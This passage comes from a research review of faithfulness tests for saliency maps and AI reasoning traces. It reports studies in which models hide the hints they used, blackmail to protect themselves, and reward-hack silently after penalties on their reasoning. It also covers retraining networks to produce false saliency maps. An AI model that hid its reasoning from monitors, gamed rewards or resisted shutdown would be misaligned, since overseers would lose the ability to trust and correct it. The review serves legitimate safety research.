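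The low rates of acknowledgement count against the explanations the models gave afterwards but not against the traces, since anyone reading a trace would have seen the sentence about hating humans. The explanations typically left out that sentence and included respectable reasons instead, such as a wish to cover diverse fields.

Some of the acknowledgement rates may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only when an answer omitted the item, but it reports 30,000 follow-ups, one for every answer with an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its answers after a plausible reason, so it had no omission to explain in those cases. If all its acknowledgements came from the other 56.4%, the rate among them would be about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

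### A saliency map for a trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every part of a trace with a method called AttriCoT. They split the prompt, trace and answer into units, such as sentences, and delete one earlier unit at a time. After each deletion they measure how likely the model is to write each later unit exactly as it did before. They then fit a linear model for each later unit t:

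log P(unit t | earlier units) ≈ c + Σₛ βₛₜ · zₛ

Here zₛ is 1 if unit s is present and 0 if it is missing, and the log probability is an average per token. The coefficient βₛₜ is the importance of unit s to unit t. In the triangle example, deleting "the hypotenuse is 13" would probably make "the perimeter is 30" less likely, so the first sentence would get a high score for its importance to the second. LIME scores patches of an image in much the same way. A question and trace with 50 units in total need about 50 passes through the model.

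Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measuring how far the probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT did better than an earlier sentence-masking method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also did much better than asking a language model which units mattered. On grade-school maths, one model's rankings of its own units scored 107 at best, compared with 231 for AttriCoT.

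The evaluation is close to circular because AttriCoT also computes its scores by deleting units and measuring the same probabilities. It mostly tests whether the effects of deleting single units predict the effect of deleting several together. The main comparison also lacks a random ranking, the baseline that standard saliency methods failed to beat in ROAR. And a unit can affect the wording of later text without affecting the answer. If a trace contains "let N be the original number", deleting that sentence makes every later "N" less likely, even if the model could solve the problem as well without the symbol.

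### When the model notices the edit

Deleted or rewritten steps can be off-distribution too, and a language model, unlike an image classifier, can react to them in the text it writes next. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on problems all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs, among other things, and let each model continue. The models nearly always recovered. After a passage about the US Constitution, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to its maths problem.

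Under the 2023 scoring, an answer that stays the same after a mistake is planted in the trace suggests that the model ignored the trace. But these models often detect the mistake and reject it. A model can also correct an error without comment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that states a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but later uses 13 when adding up the three sides. The final answer is the same whether a model ignores a mistake, corrects it openly or corrects it silently, so researchers also have to read the text that follows the mistake.

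Recovery depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. In one comparison, the strongest model, QwQ-32B, recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, even when a much weaker model had written the beginning. The weakest recovered on 65% to 67%, regardless of which model wrote the beginning. This kind of test may therefore be better evidence about a model's ability than about its traces.

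Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, unlike in 2023. This may have happened because the rewriting removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which made up about 15% of sentences in normal traces but less than 8% after paraphrasing. By the original logic, the drop would be evidence of a code hidden in the wording, but the loss of doubt is a simpler explanation. The models continued in the more confident style, and several wrote traces about 60% shorter when the edit came early.

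In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid unnatural edits by having the model write the replacement. They return to a point in the trace, generate many possible next sentences, and keep those with the meaning they want to test. They tried this in a scenario where models can resort to blackmail to protect themselves. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. Sentences the model generated had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

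Handwritten sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text 65% of the time, compared with 67% for generated ones. Since the handwritten sentences barely changed the outcome, the models probably returned to their original plan later. But unnatural edits can also have large effects, as the inserted commands about Einstein show. The effect of an unnatural edit can be too large or too small, and its size isn't enough to tell which.

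### When another step does the same job

Redundancy can hide a step's importance even when the edit is natural. Suppose two sentences in a trace give the hypotenuse as 13. Deleting either one leaves the answer at 30, so both get a score near zero, although deleting both might change the answer. ROAR has the same limitation, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the correct answer from other steps after an important one was removed or altered.

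A model can also write a step again after it was removed. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the trace, then measured the effect of its absence. With this correction, sentences that formed a plan stood out in the blackmail traces, where all kinds of sentence had previously seemed about equally important.

Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed without them. So writing these statements, which a reader would naturally take as the motive, had little effect. A motive could still influence the model without appearing in the trace.

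### Measures that disagree

Researchers often reduce these tests to a single faithfulness score and use it to rank methods or models, but for saliency maps the rankings have not been stable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers calculated such scores inconsistently, which significantly affected the results, and that the scores could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that deletion, insertion and retraining tests rank the same methods differently. It also cites work in which Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, outscored leading methods on existing measures.

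If the measures for traces all captured one quality, training a model to score better on one should also raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), using a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled several traces for each question from three small models, scored the traces on one of six measures, and trained the model either to imitate the best trace or to prefer it to the worst. They then checked the trained model on all six measures. Four came from the 2023 tests, and a fifth compared SHAP scores for the trace with those for the answer. For the sixth, they made the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the trace and checked whether its answer changed.

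Among the four measures from 2023, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 cases. Random changes would be expected to do so in half the cases, and interchangeable measures would do so in far more than 96. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. The two measures conflict because a model does well on the paraphrase test by keeping its answer and on the mistake test by changing it. Training on the unlearning measure improved the others more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. Most gains were small, averaging between 0.01 and 0.02 on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1.

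Truncation and filler scores were the most likely to improve when training targeted another of the four tests. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both tests remove the trace. When Sun and colleagues merged a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on filler, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrase score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

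A high truncation score supports the claim that a model's answers depend on its traces on the kind of question tested, but it doesn't show that the traces mean what they appear to mean. The model that learned to solve mazes from the search logs of other mazes might well score highly, although none of its traces described a valid search. A low score supports only the claim that the model could reach the same answer from what remained after truncation. Sun and colleagues accept that no measure can serve as the standard for judging the others, because nobody has an independent record of how the models reached their answers.

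## Experiments that plant a known cause

Researchers lack a record of how a network reached its answer, but they can know one of the causes by planting it themselves. For example, they can train a network to respond only to a white box, or add to a prompt a sentence that changes the model's answer. An accurate explanation should then show the influence of that box or sentence.

### Networks trained to follow a known rule

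A common test of saliency maps, the pointing game, checks whether a map highlights the region that people expect to matter. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, point out that a network might recognise a baseball bat from the player and the glove. A correct map would then highlight the player and the glove and fail the test, while a wrong map that highlighted the bat would pass. The test is therefore unreliable when the network relies on something unexpected, which is when a saliency map would be most useful.

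Their benchmark, SMERF, avoids this by fixing the network's reasoning in advance. Each image is a black 64-by-64-pixel square with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The letter is A, B or missing, and each box is present or missing, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. Kim and colleagues label the images according to a rule, train a network on them, and check that it classifies new images of every kind correctly. They also compare images that differ in only one object, to confirm which objects the prediction depends on.

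They used seven rules. Two depend on a single object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present", and the other five depend on several objects. In one of those five, when the small box is present, the answer is 1 only if the large box is there too. When the small box is missing, the answer is 1 for B and 0 for A.

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods and measured how much of each map's total score fell on the objects that mattered, counting more than half as a success. On the simple rules, every method averaged above half except the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image), guided backpropagation and the closely related DeconvNet. Every method did worse on the complex rules, where even integrated gradients and DeepLIFT averaged only about half. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in the image whichever rule the network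 followed, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

The drop from simple to complex rules is more convincing than the ranking of the methods. If the network receives black pixels as zeros, multiplying by the input removes the background from the map, as it did with the handwritten digits. In an image with only the two boxes, random scores multiplied by the input would put about 86% of their total on the large box (100 of 116 white pixels), which would count as a success if the rule was about that box. The four methods that did badly on the simple rules don't multiply by the input. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below half on its worst kind of image, even for the simple rules.

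### Hints in the prompt

With a language model, planting a cause in the prompt is easier than training a new model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the right answers, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning traces.

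A hint test provides less ground truth than SMERF. Kim and colleagues knew the whole rule, so they could tell when a map highlighted something irrelevant. With a hint, researchers know one thing the trace should contain, but not whether the rest is accurate.

The best-known hint test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They asked each question with and without a hint, and tested six types of hint.

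| Hint | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Someone's opinion about the answer, such as a Stanford professor's |
| Consistency | An earlier reply in which the model supposedly chose that answer |
| Visual pattern | A mark beside the right option in worked examples, and beside the hinted option in the question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that include an answer |
| Grader hacking | Code that seems to show which answer the grader will accept |
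| Unethical information | A statement that the model has gained unauthorised access, followed by the answer |

A hint counts as used if the model switches to the hinted option when the hint is added. For example, Claude answered D to one question without a hint, but answered C when the metadata pointed to C. Its trace never mentioned the metadata.

Some switches would have happened without the hint. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues assume that random switches are spread evenly across the other options. As an invented example, suppose a question has four options, 30% of answers switch to the hinted one, and 4% switch to the remaining two combined. Chance then accounts for about 2% per option, so the hint caused about 28 of every 30 switches to the hinted option.

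Averaged over the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the type that includes the "unauthorised access" prompt, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

Both models also mentioned hints less often on the harder questions in GPQA than on those in MMLU. The relative drop was 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. This is consistent with the idea that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning, because a model can copy a letter from a tag without reasoning, however hard the question is.

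Chen and colleagues next tried to raise these rates by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

In a further experiment, researchers rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In those environments, a monitor that relied on the trace would have missed almost all of this cheating. Instead of mentioning the hint, the model often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

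The result may not extend to cheating that takes planning. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that none of the tasks was hard enough to require a reasoning trace.

### Who decides whether a trace mentions the hint

Later work on open models found much higher acknowledgment rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve models with similar hints on 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. The hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding those from one hint type that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for its answer. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

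DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which could explain the gap, as could changes to the model since the earlier study or a looser judging standard.

The choice of judge alone can change the measured rate of acknowledgement by almost 13 percentage points. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. The second accepted everything the patterns caught and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

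| Hint | Changed answers | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The 74.4% figure for the patterns alone is doubtful because the paper's results for each hint type average about 82%. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent.

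The classifiers disagree over sycophancy hints mostly because mentioning a hint is different from depending on it. A trace might mention the professor's opinion in passing and then give other reasons for the same answer. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The second classifier accepted 883 of the sycophancy traces that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet accepted.

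The models' rankings changed too. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Young did not check any of the classifiers against human labels, so it isn't clear which is the most accurate. The better standard also depends on the purpose. A passing reference to unauthorised access would be enough to alert a monitor, but someone who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs evidence that the answer depended on the hint.

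Random answer switches may also lower some of these rates. Young compared one run with the hint and one without, and didn't correct for such switches. Under the reordering hint, which added no text, 186 of 5,976 answers (about 3%) switched to the target option. If answers switch by chance roughly that often, about 186 of the 650 switches under the consistency hint were unrelated to the hint. Excluding them would raise Sonnet's rate for that hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

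Keyword searches found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and the prompt didn't ask for sources.

### Whether a trace has to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mislabel incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it can leave out the hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately. The disagreement is partly about the definition of faithfulness, since Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be complete.

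Their evidence comes mainly from three small models. When the models followed a hint, at least 80% of their traces did not mention it, as in earlier work, but many of these traces passed other tests. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that affected the answer, meaning that the model changed its answer after the researchers made it unlearn that step.

They also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n sampled traces follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance is

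1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and more samples made little difference for metadata or visual hints. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because a model that was truly unfaithful wouldn't mention the hint however often they sampled it.

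That interpretation is hard to accept. The measure has to rise with k whenever any trace mentions the hint. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. If the chance were close to zero, the curve would stay almost flat, as it did for the other hints. A monitor also normally reads only the trace that led to the answer, so a mention in another sample doesn't help it.

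Their strongest argument separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the original prompt, xₕ the prompt with the hint, and c and cₕ the traces the model writes for each. If pₕ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of pₕ(xₕ, c) − pₕ(x, c)

indirect effect = average of pₕ(x, cₕ) − pₕ(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take a trace written under the hint, put it after the prompt without the hint, and see how far it moves the answer. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and trace. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, and swapping only the trace raises it to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

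For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the traces did not mention the professor. So these traces influenced the answer and didn't just explain one the model had already settled on. But an argument that a model constructs to justify a hinted answer would also make that answer more likely. Zaman and Srivastava show that a trace can influence the answer without disclosing the hint.

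The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues more broadly that these tests set a higher standard for language models than we set for people. Human decisions depend on many factors, and nobody expects an explanation to list them all. Like Lanham and colleagues, the essay also says that a trace can be accurate even if the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. METR similarly argues that most safety analyses may not need traces to be faithful in every situation.

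Every explanation leaves something out, which is a good reason not to require a reasoning trace to list every influence. It is a weaker reason to excuse a trace for omitting a hint that was enough to change the answer. Anthropic compares the hint to a note slipped to a student before an exam. If the student copied the answer from the note and then wrote out a derivation without mentioning it, we wouldn't excuse the omission.

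### Hints that take work to follow

The hints in these studies were easy to use, so the studies couldn't test the argument that a model must write down whatever it can't compute silently. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested that argument on Gemini models with hints that required a calculation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from several developers.

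In the simple version, a tag in the prompt contained a wrong answer. In the complex version, the model had to work out the wrong answer from an arithmetic expression. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. To make sure models weren't following hints only because they didn't know the answer, they used GPQA questions that each model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts.

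For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always acknowledged this in its reasoning. Developers release only summaries of some models' reasoning, including that of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the figures for those models reflect what the summaries mention.

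The drop doesn't prove that difficulty forces disclosure. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode the hint, or because having to reason about the hint explicitly makes the model less likely to use it. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these explanations.

They also tried five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty, and measured how much more accurately each model decoded them when it could write before answering. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, writing raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Opus 4.8. One model may need a trace for a task that another can do without one, so developers would have to repeat this measurement for each new model.

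The models usually mentioned hints even when they could have decoded them silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it varied by model and kind of hint, but never exceeded 30%. This is encouraging for monitoring, as long as training doesn't make models stop mentioning hints.

### Influences on answers that need a trace

Bürger and colleagues define four levels of necessity because a model may need a trace to reach its answer without needing it to process the influence a monitor is meant to detect. In their diagnosis example, that influence is the patient's age.

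| Level | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the trace to reach its answer | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach its answer | It must convert laboratory values in writing, but can then factor in age in a single step |
| 2 | The model can't process the influence separately from the trace | Age subtly biases the written reasoning as it goes along |
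| 3.m | Processing the influence takes at least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to it | The model must work through the implications of age for m tokens in a row |

Each level also meets the conditions of the levels above it in the table. Even at the last level, the model might write unrelated words while it processes the patient's age.

The same distinctions apply to cheating. A model may need a long trace to understand a programming task and realise that it can't solve it, but it may then need no further reasoning to plan to cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. This is Level 1, and the trace could show all the work on the task without showing the decision to cheat.

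To measure disclosure, Bürger and colleagues run the model many times with an attribute in the prompt and many times without it. Let p₁₁ be the probability of the target answer (here, the correct diagnosis) when the attribute is present and the model writes a trace. Let p₀₁ be the same probability when the attribute is missing. Then

R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

This is a lower bound on the share of correct responses that the attribute influenced. It has the same form as Chen and colleagues' correction for chance: subtract what would have happened anyway, then divide by what did happen. If π_Z is the share of correct responses whose traces use the attribute in their reasoning, the score is

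min(1, π_Z / R)

With invented values of p₁₁ = 0.60, p₀₁ = 0.45 and π_Z = 0.02, the model gets 60 of every 100 diagnoses right with the attribute and 45 without it. The attribute therefore influenced at least 15 of the 60 correct responses, so R = 0.25. Only 2% of the correct responses use it in their traces, which gives a score of 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. A score of 1 would mean that at least 25% of the correct responses use the attribute in their traces.

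R can be well below the true share. Suppose a model relies on a laboratory value whenever it has one, but can still reach the right diagnosis from other evidence half the time without it. Then R is 0.5, although the value influenced every response.

Bürger and colleagues calculate a score only if the attribute raises the probability of the correct answer by more than 8 percentage points. For Level 1, they also require that the model give that answer less than 1% of the time when it has to respond immediately. This rules out the model having chosen the answer before it began to write.

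The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B on a thyroid dataset with ten possible diagnoses and 22 attributes per patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either attribute, so both scores were close to zero. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible conditions, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1.

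The 19% and 24% averages include only patients for whom the attribute made enough difference to pass the filters.

For one diagnosis, the researchers also tested whether the attribute could have influenced the answer after the model finished the necessary reasoning. They took traces written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. They then inserted the attribute into the prompt, froze the model's internal record of the trace up to that point, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The attribute must therefore have had most of its influence while the model was reasoning, which places these failures at Level 2 or higher.

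It isn't clear that the model was hiding its use of the patient's sex. Normal ranges for some laboratory values may differ between men and women, so the model might apply the right range without writing down why, as a doctor might. The patient's sex could also affect close decisions throughout the trace, or the model could reason about it internally without writing it down. Leaving out the reason for choosing a range would be harmless in a diagnosis, but the same omission would be a problem for someone checking the traces for sex bias.

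These failures are consistent with the results on complex hints, where a model has to spend many steps decoding the hint. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at Level 3.m when m is large enough and training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning. They did not test this, and the largest model they studied has 31 billion parameters. No one has measured which level dangerous behaviour usually falls into, so developers can't yet tell whether it would look more like the arithmetic hints or the patient's sex.

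The method also judges sets of traces, not single ones. Answers vary by chance, so a different answer without the attribute doesn't show that the attribute caused the original one. Two runs might produce identical traces with the attribute present, but only one might change its answer when the attribute is missing. Judging each trace by whether the answer changed would then label only one of the two identical traces as influenced.

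The score can therefore show that a model's traces tend to leave out the patient's sex, but not which diagnoses the omission affected. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the right traces mentioned the patient's sex, because a model whose traces listed every attribute as an influence every time would score 1. Integrated gradients similarly highlighted nearly every object in the SMERF images, which Kim and colleagues could count as a failure because their rules determined which objects were irrelevant. Bürger and colleagues' experiments never establish that an attribute had no influence, so they give no basis for counting a trace as wrong when it lists one.

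## What happens when training acts on the explanation

In most of the experiments so far, nobody had trained the model to give a particular explanation. Rewarding or penalising a model for what its explanation contains puts the explanation under optimisation pressure. A saliency map comes under this pressure only if someone applies it on purpose, but a reasoning trace can come under it by accident, even when the developer wants to avoid it.

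### Retraining a network to change its maps

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a program that predicts people's incomes relies on race or sex. The developer finds that it does and, instead of fixing it, retrains it until the saliency map stops highlighting those features. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) did this with a classifier trained on a standard income dataset. The original map gave race and sex high scores and the new one did not, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator without the original model or its training data would have nothing to compare the new map with.

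In their main experiments, they retrained three ImageNet classifiers to produce different saliency maps while still classifying correctly. One goal was to make the maps highlight the frame of the image, wherever the object was. The others were to lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and to move the map's centre of mass. The maps came from GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The retraining succeeded on more than half of 10,000 new images in 17 of the 18 combinations of network, map method and goal.

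Making a map highlight a specific wrong object was harder. Heo and colleagues combined pictures of elephants and fire trucks and tried to swap the maps for the two labels, so that the map for "elephant" would highlight the fire truck. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images on which the swap succeeded.

| Network | LRP, "elephant" | LRP, "fire truck" | GradCAM, "elephant" | GradCAM, "fire truck" |
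|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 | 70.0 |
| ResNet50 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Across all the retrained networks, accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, from starting values of 72% to 76%.

Retraining changes a network's weights, so the new maps might correctly describe a network that now relies on different pixels. Heo and colleagues checked this with a deletion test on one retrained DenseNet121. Deleting pixels in the original map's order of importance harmed the old and new networks almost equally. Using the new map's order did less harm than deleting random pixels. The retrained network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, so the new map was wrong. Images with deleted pixels differ from the training data, but this affects both networks alike.

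GradCAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing them doesn't protect a method against this kind of retraining. SmoothGrad's averaging gave more protection. Heo and colleagues could get a convincing false map from SmoothGrad only by losing around 10% in top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among the network's five best guesses).

### Why the gradient is free to change

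Retraining costs so little accuracy because real data constrain a network's gradient much less than they constrain its answers. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient map is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. Now suppose the bank adds taxes as a third feature, and everyone pays 40% of their income in tax. Then 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the map suggests that only money matters.

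The new map is a correct gradient, since an applicant's score would rise sharply if their income rose while their taxes stayed the same. But no such applicant exists, so the map is accurate only about cases the bank will never see. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix this. For a man with an income of 1 (in scaled units), the three scores are 0.9, 400.1 and −400. They add up to the correct total of 1.0, so the map would pass a completeness check.

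Photographs probably have a similar structure. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and natural images seem to occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Let D be the number of pixel values and d the much smaller number of independent directions along the surface. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier whose gradient is bounded, and any target map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same outputs everywhere on the surface and whose map satisfies

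mean squared error from the target ≤ d/D

with the scores scaled so that none is larger than 0.5 in size. The outputs on the surface determine the gradient in the d directions that run along it, and each of those directions adds a squared error of at most 1. They place no limit on the gradient in the other D − d directions, so it can match the target there exactly. If the surface had 1,000 directions in a space of 150,528 (the first number is invented), the error would be at most 0.007.

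The theorem covers the plain gradient, gradient times input and one form of LRP. It guarantees less for a target map that highlights only a few pixels, because the average error over all pixels can be small even if those few are wrong. It shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and training might not find it.

Anders and colleagues retrained networks on three sets of small images so that their saliency maps would show the number 42. On new images, the maps closely resembled this target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single retrained network produced misleading maps under plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. LIME and SHAP can also be misleading because they query the model on artificially altered inputs, where it may behave differently than on real data.

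Anders and colleagues tested their account of the cause by removing the part of each gradient that points away from the data. In the bank example, the honest and disguised maps both become roughly (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), with gender ranked first again. In the image experiments, the correction made the maps of the original and retrained networks look alike again. The retraining had therefore worked mainly through directions in which real data don't vary. But estimating those directions took about 48 hours on four processors for CIFAR10, one of the sets of small images, and would be much harder for ImageNet.

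### Penalties on what a model writes

Training can also make a reasoning trace stop matching the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer sees a model writing about cheating and penalizes such thoughts. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. In an invented example, an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and the penalty cancels the reward for passing.

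| Behaviour | Average reward for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheating, mentioned in the trace | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes silent cheating earn the most, whereas without it both kinds of cheating would earn 1 and training would not favour either. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising bad thoughts can remove the thoughts without removing the behaviour.

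The result should depend on how much the model relies on the trace to carry out the behaviour. If it can't cheat without writing out a plan, the outcome in the last row of the table can't occur, and the penalty might reduce cheating. Shortcuts that take little reasoning, such as hard-coding the expected test results, are more likely to continue without being mentioned in the trace.

Penalising only the final answer can also affect the trace. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models trained by reinforcement learning in toy environments. When researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had used a certain form of cheating to complete a task, its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. Penalising other properties of the output also removed them from the reasoning, even when they were relevant to completing the task.

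This is what we would expect from how reinforcement learning works. It makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before earning a high reward, including the trace. For a prompt x, the average reward that follows a trace t is

Σ_y p(y | x, t) · r(y)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Suppose the answer mentions cheating 80% of the time after a trace that mentions it, and 20% of the time after a trace that doesn't. A penalty of 1 for each mention in the answer then costs the first trace 0.6 more than the second on average, although the penalty never looks at the trace. The same weights also write both the trace and the answer, so a habit that the model learns for one can spread to the other.

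This weakens OpenAI's argument that incriminating content can survive in a trace if developers put no direct pressure on it. Developers almost always train chat models' answers to look helpful and harmless, which may put indirect pressure on traces. The researchers suspect the effect extends to more realistic settings, but their evidence so far comes from toy settings.

### Google's accidental penalty

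Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which a penalty reached a model's trace by mistake. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, which concerns reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run that was not part of any production model.

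| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared, relative to the start |
| Up 26% | How common features associated with reward hacking were in the model's solutions, relative to the start |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently |

Anyone who read only the run's traces would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, but the solutions suggested that it had risen modestly.

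The 61% fall probably means that the model used the telltale words much less often while still mentioning most of its hacks, not that it openly discussed 61% fewer hacks. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were open and 11 silent. If the open ones had fallen by 61%, to 35, and made up 63.6% of the total at the end, the total would have dropped to about 54, which is hard to reconcile with a 26% rise in the features associated with hacking. If the number of hacks instead grew in line with those features, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only 10%.

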